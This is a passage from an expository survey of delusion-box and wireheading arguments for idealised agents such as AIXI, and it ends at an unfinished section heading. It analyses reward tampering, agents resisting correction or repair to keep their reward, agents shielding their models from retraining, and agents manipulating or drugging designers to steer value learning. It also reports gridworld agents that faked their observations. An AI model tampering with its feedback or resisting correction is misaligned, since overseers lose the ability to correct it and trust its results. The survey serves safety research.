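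The bound assumes that an agent gets nothing if it tries to use a box that isn't there, and perfect reward if it ignores the box in a world without one. Both assumptions favour staying out, which makes the bound conservative, and neither is likely to hold. If there is no box, the part of the action addressed to it may do nothing, and the agent can go on earning r from the inner environment. Trying the box is then worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × r, which is more than r for any p above zero. With r = 0.9 and only a 10% chance that the box exists, trying it is worth 0.91. On this more realistic assumption, the agent doesn't need to be two thirds sure that the box exists before trying it.

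*AIXIjs* includes a simulation in which an approximation of AIXI explores a small maze, looking for a tile that gives 100 points three times out of four. Another tile lets the agent modify its sensors so that every later reward reads about 10¹⁶. The agent can plan only six moves ahead, so it searches normally until this second tile is within six moves, then goes straight to it and stops doing anything useful. The simulation illustrates the argument but is hardly independent evidence for it, since the programmers built the agent to pick whichever plan had the highest expected reward. It does show that an agent can behave well for a while merely because it can't plan far enough ahead to reach the tile that modifies its sensors.

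The argument also needs p to become high enough. Ring and Orseau assume this, and Hibbard adds that exploration can bring p arbitrarily close to 1. Not every agent will explore that much. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), some priors prevent AIXI from ever settling on the best actions, and it may keep following a poor policy as long as that policy does tolerably well. *AIXIjs* describes an agent that starts out almost sure that the squares next to it are traps. It would lose 5 points a step forever in a trap but loses only 1 a step by waiting, so it stays in its corner and never learns that there are no traps. An agent with similar beliefs about delusion boxes would never try one. Designers can make an agent explore more, for example by having it act for a while as if one randomly chosen hypothesis were true, but this would also help it find the box.

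The inequality is sound, and the idea is older than the paper. *Delusion box*, an entry on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and AI, notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky had previously argued that AIXI would find ways to control its reward channel instead of doing what its users were trying to teach it. Ring and Orseau add a threshold and a comparison with agents that don't pursue reward at all.

### Faked goals and easy predictions

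The goal-seeking agent wants to satisfy its goal quickly because the value of success halves with each step of delay. Suppose that reaching the goal in the inner environment takes ten actions, but the box could satisfy it with three faked observations. Without the box, success is worth at most 2⁻¹⁰. If the agent assigns probability p to the box existing, using it has an expected value of at least p × 2⁻³. The agent will therefore use the box at the latest once p exceeds 2⁻⁷, or 1 in 128 (about 0.8%).

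This threshold is so low mainly because the agent is impatient. If each step of delay reduced the value of success by 1% instead of half, the same calculation would give a bound of 0.99⁷, or about 0.93. That bound is again conservative, since a patient agent could try the box, see that nothing happened, and return to the real task. The bound also depends on the length of that task. If the agent could reach the goal in the world as quickly as it could fake it, the bound would be 1, and the box would offer no advantage.

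Critics have objected that "goal-seeking" is a misleading name for this agent, because its goal is a function of its observations alone, whereas people who set a goal usually want something to be true of the world. Everitt and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver, makes itself appear to be at its destination, and stops driving. The passenger wanted to arrive, and a car with that goal would have no reason to exploit the bug. The critics are right, and their objection limits the result to agents whose goal is to see certain things, excluding agents with goals about the world. As a remedy, Hibbard proposes defining the utility function on a learned model of the environment, in an attempt to build an agent with goals about the world.

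The prediction-seeking agent would use the box to make its observations easy to predict. An agent that predicts by weighing programs will make roughly −log ρ(q) errors before it has learned an environment q of weight ρ(q), because each wrong prediction eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The environments that contain a delusion box have more combined weight than the complicated environment the agent is actually in, so it should discover the box before it has learned the rest of its environment. If the environments with boxes had a combined weight of 2⁻²⁰ and the true one had a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the agent would need about 20 errors to become convinced of the box and up to about 1,000 to learn everything else. Once convinced, it can program the box to output endless zeros and never make another error.

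Hibbard writes that these arguments "are not complete proofs though they are written formally". Ring and Orseau say much the same and call them statements and arguments instead of theorems and proofs. The argument about prediction is the loosest. It only compares how quickly the agent can learn two things, while the arguments about reward and goals work out the value of using the box or leaving it alone. It is still persuasive, since it's hard to see how a complicated world could be easier to predict than a row of zeros. Hibbard also notes that none of the arguments depends on AIXI's particular way of assigning probabilities, so they apply to many agents besides AIXI.

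### Equal histories

All four utility functions are percept-based, meaning they take only a history as input. If two futures have the same history, each agent must value them equally, whatever else differs. A cleaning robot with such a utility function is indifferent between a clean house and one with dirt only in places the robot will never look. Heinisch, in *Universal agents and utility functions*, compares AIXI's calculation to maximising the bars on a screen without being able to connect them to any pattern in the environment.

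Indifference to where its percepts come from removes one reason for an agent to stay out of the box, but the agent will enter only if the box also offers better percepts than the world does. For a reward-seeker it nearly always will, and for a knowledge-seeker it usually won't, although both have percept-based utility. Similarly, in Nozick's thought experiment, a mental state theory implies that a life in the tank is no worse than an ordinary life that feels the same, and the machine's library supplies experiences that feel better.

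Using the box always changes the history, because the program d is part of the agent's action. A utility function over histories could therefore penalise the agent for using it. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid in which an agent should push a diamond to a goal area but can also stick pictures of diamonds on its camera lens. A reward function that takes both actions and observations as input could give reward only for one exact route (up one square, right, then stop), so the agent would gain nothing from the pictures. They think this is impractical, because anyone who could write such a reward function could program the route directly. But it shows that having a utility function over histories isn't enough to make an agent use the box. The reward-seeker uses it because its utility depends only on the rewards in its history.

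The reward-seeker can also stay well informed, because it needs to falsify only the reward. The robot with the dirty floor can collect full reward while looking at the dirt. Unlike the user of Nozick's machine, it has contact with reality, but it values that contact only as a means to reward.

Some reward-driven agents cannot fool their reward function without obscuring their own view of the world. In Everitt and colleagues' grid, the agent and its reward function share one camera, so a fake diamond that fools the reward function also covers part of what the agent sees. The agent gets the highest reward by covering all four visible squares with fakes and then moving to the goal area without a clear view. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an agent that shares its observations with the reward function has some reason not to tamper, because it needs information, and that separate inputs remove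 this reason. The reward-seeker is closer to having separate inputs, so its incentive to tamper is about as strong as it could be.

### Agents that can lose their code

So far the agents have had nothing to lose by using the box. Ring and Orseau next place the agent's code inside the inner environment, which can read and rewrite it. An infinitely fast device outside that environment runs the code. An action now has three parts: the program for the box, the action on the inner environment, and the code the agent wants to run next. The agent is mortal in the sense that it may no longer be able to pursue its utility if something alters its code.

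For comparison, "Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents" defines a survival agent, whose utility is 1 whenever its code is still the original and 0 otherwise. It then considers a special case with only two possible programs: the original reward-seeker and a "simpleton", which always takes the same action and makes the box output a reward of 0. The original program sets the box to give a reward of 1 for as long as it is running. If the simpleton replaces it, the reward falls to 0 for good. Reward is therefore 1 exactly when the original code has survived. In this special case, the reward-seeker and the survival agent have the same utility at every step and the same horizon, so they behave identically.

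Unlike the rats that starved while pressing a lever, such an agent would look after its food supply first, because losing its code would end the reward. It would also have a reason to resist anyone who tried to repair it, since editing its code is the one thing that could hurt it. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) discusses a related worry that an agent able to change its own goals might make its goal trivial and then strive only to survive.

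The result depends heavily on what replaces the agent. Heinisch describes the Simpleton Gambit, a case from an earlier paper by Orseau and Ring in which an agent can have maximal utility if it becomes a simpleton. If the replacement program in the survival argument also left the box set to 1, the reward would continue whether or not the original code survived, and the reward-seeker would have no reason to protect itself. It protects its code only to keep the reward coming. Ring and Orseau say that the equivalence holds more generally "under reasonable circumstances" and that a learning agent should eventually behave the same way, but they prove neither claim. The first is plausible because few accidents would destroy an agent and leave a perfect reward signal running.

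The range of rewards that designers choose may also matter. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, define death differently, as the point after which an agent receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that this is equivalent to receiving a reward of 0 for ever. An agent that knows its environment will therefore avoid certain death if its rewards are never negative, but will seek it if they are always negative. If designers shifted the reward range from 0 to 1 to −1 to 0, the best reward a delusion box could give would be 0, the same as death. The agent would still prefer the box to ordinary life, but would have no reason to prefer the box to death.

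Martin and colleagues also prove that the longer AIXI lives, the more confident it becomes that it will survive, whatever the true danger. It may still believe that some action it hasn't tried would be fatal. This is similar to a weakness that Ring and Orseau find in the survival agent. They describe an environment that deletes the agent's code for one step whenever it chooses a certain action. Once the agent is confident enough of this, it never chooses that action again, so it won't find out if the danger later disappears.

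Mortality is a bigger problem for agents that must blind themselves to their surroundings to use the box. The goal-seeker might first look for a safe state, perhaps by hiding, eliminating threats or negotiating, or it might decide to achieve its goal in the inner environment after all. Ring and Orseau think the prediction-seeker faces a "cruel dilemma", because it must learn about its surroundings to live longer, but while learning it makes errors that it would avoid by using the box.

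### The knowledge-seeker's conditions

The knowledge-seeking agent tries to make its history as improbable as it can under its initial beliefs. Its hypotheses are programs, and its observations eliminate the ones they contradict, so an improbable history is one that has eliminated many hypotheses. Observations that the agent has programmed itself eliminate very few. They can confirm that the box exists, but the agent has to observe the inner environment to learn about it. It will therefore avoid constant use of the box. Losing its code would stop it from learning, so it also has a reason to survive, but it isn't merely a survival agent, because staying intact doesn't guarantee that it will learn anything.

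Strictly, the argument is about an agent that already knows its environment and gets utility from a history that would have been informative to a learner. Ring and Orseau expect the learner to behave similarly. In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau gives some support for this by proving that, for a class of horizon functions, the learning agent's behaviour converges to the best possible.

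According to Hibbard's *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the agent resists the box only if the box cannot generate random observations and the agent cannot predict its environment. If the box's program could toss a fair coin, each toss would halve the probability of the history, and the agent could watch coin tosses forever without learning anything about the world.

The inner environment can contain randomness too. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) defines three kinds of knowledge-seeker. The Square agent, used in the delusion box paper, has a utility of minus the probability of its history. The Shannon agent's utility is minus the logarithm of that probability. The Kullback-Leibler agent, named after a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, gets utility from becoming less uncertain about which environment it is in. As *Nonparametric General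 Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains, seeking surprise and seeking information are the same in an environment without randomness, because every surprise refutes some hypothesis. In a noisy environment, an agent is still surprised even when it has the correct hypothesis.

*AIXIjs* tested this by putting a tile that produced random percepts next to the agents' starting point. The Square and Shannon agents stopped exploring and watched the noise constantly, while the Kullback-Leibler agent explored normally. So an agent that was supposed to be immune to the delusion box can get stuck on something as simple as noise. In another test, the only randomness came from a tile that sometimes gave a reward. After 200 steps, the Kullback-Leibler agent had explored 98.8% of the maze on average, compared with 86.9% for the Square agent and 72.7% for the Shannon agent.

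*Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) had already shown that the Kullback-Leibler agent doesn't treat noise as information and avoids traps it could never leave. It should also ignore a box that tosses coins, since the tosses wouldn't change its beliefs about the world. Of these agents, it probably comes closest to caring about the world through its percepts. But it values only finding out what the world is like, so it would value learning that a house is on fire as much as learning that it isn't.

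Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeking agent may be the most suitable design for artificial general intelligence. Hibbard objects that its utility function is very specialised, and he wants a solution for agents that people design for other purposes. He also warns that it could do harm while seeking knowledge. The agent may also lose interest in the world. When the Kullback-Leibler agent in *AIXIjs* had learned everything that its model left uncertain, all its actions became equally worthless and it wandered at random. It would then have had no reason to avoid a delusion box.

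## Designs for agents that value the world and not their percepts

Ring and Orseau gave all four of their agents percept-based utility, and three of the four use the delusion box. An obvious remedy is to give the agent a utility function about the world. Although an agent receives only percepts, other things can matter to it if its model of the world is good enough. It chooses each action before the resulting percepts arrive, so it has to predict them, and a good enough model lets it predict the action's other effects too and choose on the basis of those. People also learn about the world only through their senses, and the same ability lets them refuse Nozick's original offer, as most survey respondents do.

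### Three diamonds or a hundred pictures

Suppose a designer wants diamonds. The agent can mine, which yields 3 diamonds and percepts that show 3, or it can program the delusion box, which yields no diamonds and percepts that show 100. An agent whose utility is the number of diamonds in its percepts will use the box, while an agent whose utility is the number of diamonds in the world will mine. Both agents make the same predictions and differ only in which predicted number they try to maximize.

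The world-based agent can still try the box by mistake if its beliefs are wrong. Suppose it gives probability p to the box being a real and very productive mine. The box is then worth 100p diamonds, which is more than 3 if p exceeds 3%. The agent would try the box but leave once it found out that the diamonds were fake, whereas the percept-based agent stays even though it knows they are fake.

### Utility on a learned model

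Hibbard builds a world-based agent in two steps. The agent first learns a model of its environment, and then calculates utility from the states of that model. If h is the history, the model q is the program that makes P(h | q) · ρ(q) as large as possible, where ρ(q) is a prior weight that favours short programs. The utility of the history is

u(h) = Σ_z P(z | h, q) · u_q(h, z)

where z is a possible sequence of the model's hidden states. For example, if the model gives 90% to the agent having dug up 3 diamonds and 10% to its having dug up 3 pieces of glass, the utility is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7.

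The agent still calculates u(h) from its history, which is its only information. The utility is world-based because u_q scores the hidden states, and the history is only evidence about them. Hibbard insists that this evidence include the agent's actions as well as its observations. If an agent has just told the box to display a hundred diamonds, its history contains that instruction, so a good model will represent the instruction as the cause of the picture.

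Hibbard works through two small environments. In one, three hidden true-or-false variables run through a cycle of seven configurations, with a 1% chance at each step that the cycle breaks. The agent can see two of the variables and gets utility when its action matches the third. It can also overwrite both variables it sees, which is a simple delusion box. It could then keep counting through the cycle for a while, but after 69 steps there would be about an even chance that the cycle had broken. Hibbard proves that an agent with the correct model never overwrites its observations. In the other environment, an agent that keeps watching can expect a utility of 0.875 per step, compared with 0.5 for one that blinds itself.

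These agents avoid the delusion box because they need information, which is a rather weak reason. Hibbard points out that an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs to observe anything. Similarly, a diamond-counting agent that could mine just as well blindfolded would be indifferent to using the box while it mined. Its designer might not mind, because the diamonds would be real. The agent in the original example has a stronger reason to refuse, because it would have to stop mining to use the box.

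An agent might also change its utility function to one that the box satisfies. Hibbard proves that it won't if it discounts the future at a constant rate, the environment can't read or write its program, and it changes itself only for a strict improvement. This is because the agent judges the change by its current utility function, under which a future devoted to percepts is bad. The condition on the environment is strong, since Ring and Orseau's mortal agents live in environments that can rewrite them.

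Hibbard presents the two environments as examples and doesn't prove that a broad class of agents avoids self-delusion. The agent also has to find what it is supposed to value in a model that didn't exist when its designer wrote the utility function. Hibbard proposes that the designer supply a specification, and that the agent look for a part of its model that matches. For an agent that should promote John Smith's health, the specification could be his name, a description and some photographs. The agent may find no match, or more than one, and Hibbard accepts that the method won't work in arbitrary environments. He expects it to work in the physical world, where designers know roughly what exists.

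### Learning what to value

Designers may not be able to specify what they want even if they know what the world contains. In *Learning What to Value* (2011), Daniel Dewey argues that reinforcement learning can only produce agents whose goal is to maximise expected reward, which isn't what people want from them. He first considers an agent that scores possible histories with its own utility function instead of receiving a reward. In *Embedded Agency* (2019), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant discuss this proposal and find it striking that a reward-driven agent works against every safeguard added to stop it wireheading, but that the problem disappears when the agent applies the utility function itself.

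However, it vanishes only for the reward signal. Dewey's utility functions take histories as input, so a function that counted the diamonds in the observations would still give the box 100. The designer has to choose a function that treats observations as evidence about the world.

Dewey's other proposal is an agent that is uncertain which utility function is right and learns about it from experience. As *Value learners & wireheading* explains the rule, the agent scores each possible future with the probabilities that it would give to the utility functions if that future came about. In symbols, the value of an action a is

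V(a) = Σ_h P(h | a) · Σ_U P(U | h) · U(h)

Suppose the agent assigns a 99% probability to its designer wanting real diamonds and 1% to her wanting pictures of diamonds. Mining produces 3 diamonds and 3 pictures, so it is worth 3 either way. The box produces no diamonds and 100 pictures, so its expected value is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the agent mines.

Now suppose the agent could persuade the designer to say that she wants pictures, and its learning rules treat whatever she says as final. Once she says it, the agent would assign the picture view a probability close to 1, so the plan "persuade her, then use the box" is worth nearly 100. In *Motivated Value Selection*, Armstrong (2015) works out when an agent that learns its values has a reason to steer what it learns, and describes an "indifferent" agent that has no such reason. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant give a cruder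 example, in which the agent drugs people to make its job easier. They conclude that "anything marked as the true repository of value gets hacked", whether it is a reward counter or a human brain. They want a pointer to human values that gives the agent no reason to tamper with whatever the pointer refers to.

A better learning rule would help in the case of the persuaded designer. If the agent understood that she said "pictures" only because it had talked her into it, it would learn little from her words about what she wanted, and the plan would be worth about 1 again. So the agent gains from manipulating her only if its learning rule ignores how the evidence came about. But the designer has to write that rule in advance, and is unlikely to think of every way an agent could influence people.

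### Reward as evidence

Everitt and Hutter try to remove the incentive to tamper without listing the forms tampering can take. In their value reinforcement learning, someone who knows the true utility function u* looks at the state s of the world and issues an honest reward, u*(s). The agent receives d(u*(s)), where d is the self-delusion function and is part of the state. The function d leaves the reward unchanged if the agent hasn't tampered with its sensor, but returns 100 whatever the honest reward was if the agent has fixed the sensor at 100. The agent aims to maximise true utility and uses the reward only to work out what u* is.

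This isn't enough to keep the agent out of the box. Suppose the agent gives 99% probability to the view that real diamonds are what matters and 1% to the view that pictures of them are, and the box shows it 100 diamonds and reports a reward of 100. If the agent trusts this reward, only the picture view can explain it, since the other view implies a reward of 0. The agent becomes certain of the picture view and values the box at 100. Everitt and Hutter's example is a chess player that loses on purpose and sets its sensor to report a win, which convinces it that the judge wanted it to lose. They prove that without a further constraint, an agent of this kind chooses exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does.

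The constraint compares two predictions about each state the agent might bring about. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent will observe reward r in state s. C(r | s) is the probability that r is the true utility of s, given the agent's uncertainty about the utility function. An action is consistency-preserving if the two probabilities are equal for every reward in every state the action could lead to. Fixing the sensor at 100 is forbidden because B(100 | s) is 1 while C(100 | s) is 0.01. Mining is allowed because the predicted reward is 3 in both cases.

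Everitt and Hutter prove that for an agent restricted to such actions, value reduces to

V(a) = Σ_s,u B(s | a) · C(u) · u(s)

The agent no longer maximizes the observed reward, so it has nothing to gain by faking it, but it can still learn from rewards. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking in a fridge for milk. Deciding to look shouldn't change your opinion about whether there is milk, but seeing milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes while you look would break this rule, because you would know beforehand what you would conclude.

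The proof assumes that B and C agree in every state where nobody has tampered with the reward, that at least one action passes the test, and that the agent acts once and receives one reward. Everitt and Hutter leave longer sequences of actions to later work. To make B and C agree in practice, they suggest deriving C from B in a few states that the designers know to be honest. In a toy model with ten candidate utility functions, two well-chosen states were enough. The reward-maximiser in this model always chose a sensor stuck at the maximum, while under most settings the constrained agent could choose only honest states.

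Some tampering passes the test. A sensor stuck at 0 is consistent in any state where every candidate utility function gives 0, though the agent gains nothing by breaking it. A more serious gap is that the agent might think its designer wants pictures of diamonds. It could then use the box to display diamonds without tampering with the reward. This is worth 1 if the agent gives that view a probability of 1%, but 4 if it gives it 4%, which is enough to make the agent stop mining.

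Everitt and Hutter use a similar case to show that defining utility over the world doesn't guarantee that an agent won't wirehead. The agent's reward sensor is part of the world too, so a utility function over states of the world could just equal the sensor's reading. To rule this out, they require utility functions that don't depend on the sensor's state.

### Judging the future by the present reward function

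The reward function in a real system is usually a program on a nearby computer, which the agent might edit. Everitt and colleagues credit Jürgen Schmidhuber with what may be the first solution, which is to have the agent score each predicted future with its current reward function. Suppose the agent could rewrite that function so that an empty mine earned 100. The rewritten function would give that future 100, but the current one, which counts diamonds, gives it 0 and gives mining 3, so the agent would choose to mine.

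An agent like this must assume something about how it will act after its reward function changes. Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with a small grid of rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the initial reward function mistakenly rewards rocks. Visiting the user corrects the mistake, and the agent can also flip the reward settings itself by standing on them. An ordinary reward-maximiser sets both rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects everything. An agent that judges by its present function, and foresees that it would work against that function once corrected, avoids the user and gathers rocks. An agent that plans as though it would always pursue its present function has no reason to avoid the user or touch the settings, and it gathers diamonds.

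So the agent that better understands its own future resists correction. The other accepts correction because it plans using a false assumption about itself. This can make it waste effort, for instance by carrying rocks to the goal area and then having to carry them out again. Everitt and colleagues don't recommend one design for every purpose, since designers may sometimes care more about protecting a reward function from accidents than about being able to change it.

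The argument uses diagrams of which variables can affect which others. However intelligent an agent is, it can have a reason to influence something only if a chain of causes runs from its action, through that thing, to its reward. For the agent that accepts correction, the argument requires two assumptions: the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions, and reward depends on the state of the world and not on the later reward function. The first assumption fails if people can read the reward function, because the agent might then change it to convince them that it will cooperate.

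Judging outcomes by the present reward function protects that function from tampering, but not its input. If the function counts diamonds in a camera picture, the delusion box still scores 100, because the function is counting diamonds in a false picture. To protect the input, Everitt and colleagues adopt Hibbard's idea of basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world.

### Beliefs that the agent can corrupt

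An agent that acts on its beliefs about diamonds may be able to change those beliefs. If it programs the delusion box to show it a hundred diamonds and then erases its record of doing so, it will have no reason to doubt that they are real, much like the user of Nozick's machine, who forgets being in the tank.

| Plan | Diamonds in its percepts | Diamonds it will believe in later | Diamonds it now expects to exist |
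|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Use the box and remember | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Use the box and erase the record | 100 | 100 | 0 |

An agent that scores plans by percepts uses the box and has no need to erase the record. An agent that scores them by the beliefs it will have later uses the box and erases the record. Only an agent that scores them by its present beliefs mines. A designer who wants an agent to avoid the box therefore has to specify both what the utility function is about and whether the agent's present or later beliefs are used to evaluate it.

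Later beliefs do no harm if the agent reaches them by honest updating, because on average they equal its present beliefs. Suppose the agent has dug up three stones and thinks there is a 90% chance that all are diamonds and a 10% chance that none are, so it expects 2.7 diamonds. If it has them tested, it has a 90% chance of coming to believe it has three diamonds and a 10% chance of coming to believe it has none, which still averages 2.7. Erasing the record is certain to move the estimate from 0 to 100, which honest updating could never do. Everitt and Hutter's consistency test applies the same fact about averages to beliefs about values.

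Scoring by present beliefs has difficulties too, because a useful agent has to keep learning, and retraining can change how its beliefs are encoded. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a belief stored as a pair of numbers. One predictive model might represent 90% confidence in the first of two states as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained model might represent the same belief as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that treats the first number as the probability of diamonds would then begin to reward the agent for avoiding them, although nothing in the mine had changed. An agent that foresaw this might protect its present model from further training. It would have no reason to interfere with training if it planned as though its present model would remain in use, provided the reward function is fixed and the model affects the world only through the agent's actions. Either way, the reward function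 has to interpret the agent's beliefs correctly. Otherwise, the agent may find beliefs that the function wrongly scores as success.

### Finding diamonds in a new model

Retraining can also replace the objects in an agent's model. If the agent's utility function refers to objects that the new model lacks, the agent has what Peter de Blanc calls an ontological crisis. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a hypothetical agent that uses classical physics and has to keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. When the agent learns quantum physics, where atoms are not clearly defined objects, its utility function no longer determines which states it prefers. The diamond agent would have a similar problem if its new model contained only particles and its designer had never specified which arrangements of particles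 count as a diamond.

De Blanc notes that percept-based utility avoids this problem because the set of possible percepts stays the same however the agent's model changes. AIXI, for example, can always identify its reward. He still finds this unsatisfactory, since reward is only a proxy for the changes that designers want to see in the world. Defining utility over the world targets those changes directly, but the definition can stop applying when the model changes.

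De Blanc translates states of the agent's new model into states of the old one, then applies the old utility function. He looks for a pair of translations, one in each direction, that lets each model reproduce the other's predictions as closely as possible. In his test, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four locations and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five. It can see when it is at either end, but the locations in between look alike. His program searched from ten random starting points, and the best translation it found matched the new right end with the old one, so the agent still wants to stand there.

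The corridor is an easy case because the agent can see its goal. Suppose the goal were instead the third of the four locations, which looks the same as the second. De Blanc's translation would give the fourth of the five new locations a utility of 1 and the middle one about 0.5, so the agent would go to the fourth. This is reasonable if the goal was to be one step from the right end, but wrong if it was to be two steps from the left end. Both descriptions pick out the same location in the old model, so its structure can't show which one the designer meant. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and adds that it would take too much computation for large models. He also suggests studying how people cope with such changes, since we still cared about warm rooms after physicists revised their theories of atoms.

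### Worlds that no percept can distinguish

Two environments might produce the same percepts whatever the agent does, even though one contains diamonds and the other contains convincing fakes. The agent cannot learn which one it is in, because every observation fits both equally well and leaves their relative probabilities unchanged. If it starts with odds of nine to one in favour of real diamonds, it will keep those odds however long it digs.

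A world-based agent can still prefer the environment with the diamonds even if it can't detect the difference, just as a person can with Nozick's machine. If it puts the odds that the diamonds are real at nine to one, a haul that looks like 3 diamonds is worth 2.7 to it, and it will take another job that offers more. But its choices depend on a prior that it can never check. If, like AIXI, it bases that prior on program length, a short program that generates pictures of diamonds could easily outweigh a longer one that simulates the geology.

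A trained agent may not represent the difference between diamonds and perfect fakes. Everitt and colleagues point out that keeping track of a task helps a model predict observations only if some possible observation would reveal how the task is going. An agent whose stones will never be tested doesn't need that distinction to predict its observations. Its designer couldn't then attach utility to the distinction, because the model wouldn't contain it.

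### Whether AIXI is a solipsist

Bensinger (2014), in *The Problem with AIXI*, accuses AIXI of "preference solipsism". The essay, mostly a dialogue with an invented defender of AIXI named Xia, mainly argues that an agent like AIXI "treats its perceptual stream as its universe" and is interested in anything outside that stream only as a means of predicting what it will perceive. This criticism covers both what AIXI wants and what it can believe, and the replies answer the point about wants better than the point about beliefs.

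Xia proposes leaving the agent as it is and correcting its behaviour with rewards. In the diamond example, the designer could punish the agent whenever it went near the box. *The Problem with AIXI* answers that the agent would only learn to predict what its programmers punish. It would notice that punishment comes when their hands are near the button, and a good reasoner would test what happens when their hands are away from it. This seems right and follows fairly directly from the agent's goal.

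The commenter jimrandomh gave a better reply, agreeing that anyone who defines utility on a sensory channel has "already lost" but seeing no reason to build AIXI-like agents that way. Utility could instead be a function of the agent's world-model, and the only remaining problem would be the hard one of writing that function. Another commenter objected that perception is all the agent has available. Perception is the agent's only evidence, but Hibbard's agents show that an agent can try to improve something other than its perceptions.

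Bensinger also thinks that AIXI's hypotheses are about itself, because each one is a possible cause of its inputs. A commenter, Cyan, who is a practising Bayesian statistician, replied that the hypotheses are programs that can model entire universes, including ones without the agent. Cyan seems to be right about diamonds, since a program that predicts a miner's percepts may well contain a mine, and a utility function could refer to that mine.

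Cyan's reply works less well for the agent's own machinery. AIXI is uncomputable, so it can't appear among the computable programs it considers, and Bensinger argues that it would never expect damage to its body to corrupt its memories. A world-based AIXI would therefore expect to remember the box even after erasing its record of it, an error that changing the utility function doesn't fix. It would have no reason to deceive itself this way, but it also wouldn't protect its memory from anyone else.

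### AIXI with other utility functions

Alex Mennen had already described a version of AIXI with utility over the environment, according to comments on Bensinger's essay. Cole Wyeth and Marcus Hutter give a more rigorous and general treatment in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, where they replace AIXI's sum of rewards with any continuous utility function over histories. They prove that an optimal policy then always exists, and that a program can approximate its value from below if it can approximate the utility function and the agent's beliefs from below. Approximating from below means producing estimates that rise toward the true value, without a known bound on the error. The second result also requires a choice about how to treat histories that end.

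Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing percepts after a while, and a general utility function has to give these unfinished histories a value. Researchers have usually read the stop as the agent's death. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, an agent can take a safe reward of 1 at each step, or gamble on an even chance of getting a reward of 2 or having everything end. If each step counts half as much as the one before, always playing safe is worth 1 and always gambling is worth 2/3. Wyeth and Hutter suggest that the stop could instead mean that the program makes no prediction about what comes next. They propose valuing such a history by its worst possible continuation. For ordinary reward sums, the two readings give the same values if 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, but they can differ if rewards can be negative. The result about approximation holds for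 the pessimistic rule and can fail if a stop means death. Wyeth and Hutter admit that ignorance alone doesn't justify such pessimism.

The new utility functions still take histories as input, so they include the percept-based functions that lead an agent into the box. They can also include the diamond-counter if the agent estimates from its history how many diamonds exist at each step, the number is capped, and later steps get less and less weight. This makes the function continuous, so an optimal policy exists. Because the estimates are right on average, that policy also maximises the expected number of real diamonds, with the same weights. Wyeth and Hutter don't discuss this case, and their approximation result may not cover it, since the estimates themselves are hard to compute. To write the function down, a designer would have to define what counts as a diamond in every program that AIXI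 considers.

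## Experiments on trained agents that can alter their own feedback

Engineers train an agent by running a learning algorithm that strengthens whatever behaviour earned reward. They don't write down the agent's utility function, so researchers have to infer what it pursues, as they do with people and rats. One way to investigate is to give an agent the chance to falsify its feedback and see whether it does, but the answer depends on which part of the feedback it can reach. An office cleaning robot could falsify its own percepts by putting tape over its camera, its score by editing the file that records how well it has cleaned, or the checker's view by sweeping dirt under a rug before the inspector comes.

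Only the tape works like a delusion box. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker receives its reward with each observation, so changing the score also changes its percepts. For a language model, by contrast, a separate program usually scores the work after the model has finished, and the training process uses that score to adjust the model, which may never see it. A language model that edits its score therefore changes the world outside it, but may not change its own percepts.

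### Tomatoes that only look watered

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) proposed experiments with the delusion box. They wrote that researchers could easily attach one to any reinforcement learning environment, but that it would be more useful to build environments where one arises naturally, such as a physics simulation in which an agent can alter the light around it. They give the example of a robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and so closes its eyes. Capping the reward wouldn't stop the robot, because it can get as much reward by closing its eyes as by cleaning the office, with less work.

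*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic et al., 2017), which Orseau co-authored, includes a small environment of this kind. The idea came from Toby Ord, who had proposed the reversal test with Bostrom. An agent walks around a grid and waters tomato plants by stepping on them. Each watered plant has a 3% chance of drying out at every step. The agent gets reward for every plant that looks watered. One square holds a bucket, and while the agent has the bucket over its head, all the plants look watered to it. A second score, hidden from the agent, counts the plants that really are watered.

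Leike and colleagues trained two standard learning algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each. Both learned to collect high rewards but did badly on the hidden score, because they altered their observations instead of watering the tomatoes.

These agents falsified their own percepts, as in the formal analysis, but they probably didn't know it. Leike and colleagues ask how an agent could tell the bucket from an ingenious device such as a sprinkler that waters every plant at once. An agent that took the bucket off would see dry plants again, but its training didn't reward it for using that clue. It had learned that standing on a certain square brings high reward. Ring and Orseau's agent, by contrast, is confident that the box exists and writes the program that deceives it. The tomato experiment shows that ordinary training can produce the behaviour Ring and Orseau predicted, but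 not that the agent prefers appearances to real tomatoes.

An agent can also falsify its feedback without maximising reward. Ring and Orseau's reward-seeker uses the delusion box because it expects more reward that way, but *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026) describes agents that took an easy option even though another would have earned more. The agents had an internal need signal, similar to hunger, which they could relieve themselves for a limited total reward. Solving the task was the best policy at every setting the experimenters checked, but agents trained with PPO, another standard algorithm, ended their episodes with the need relieved and the task unsolved in both tasks tried. They did worse than agents without the signal, and a modest penalty for relieving the need was enough to get them to do the task again.

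### Language models in the same garden

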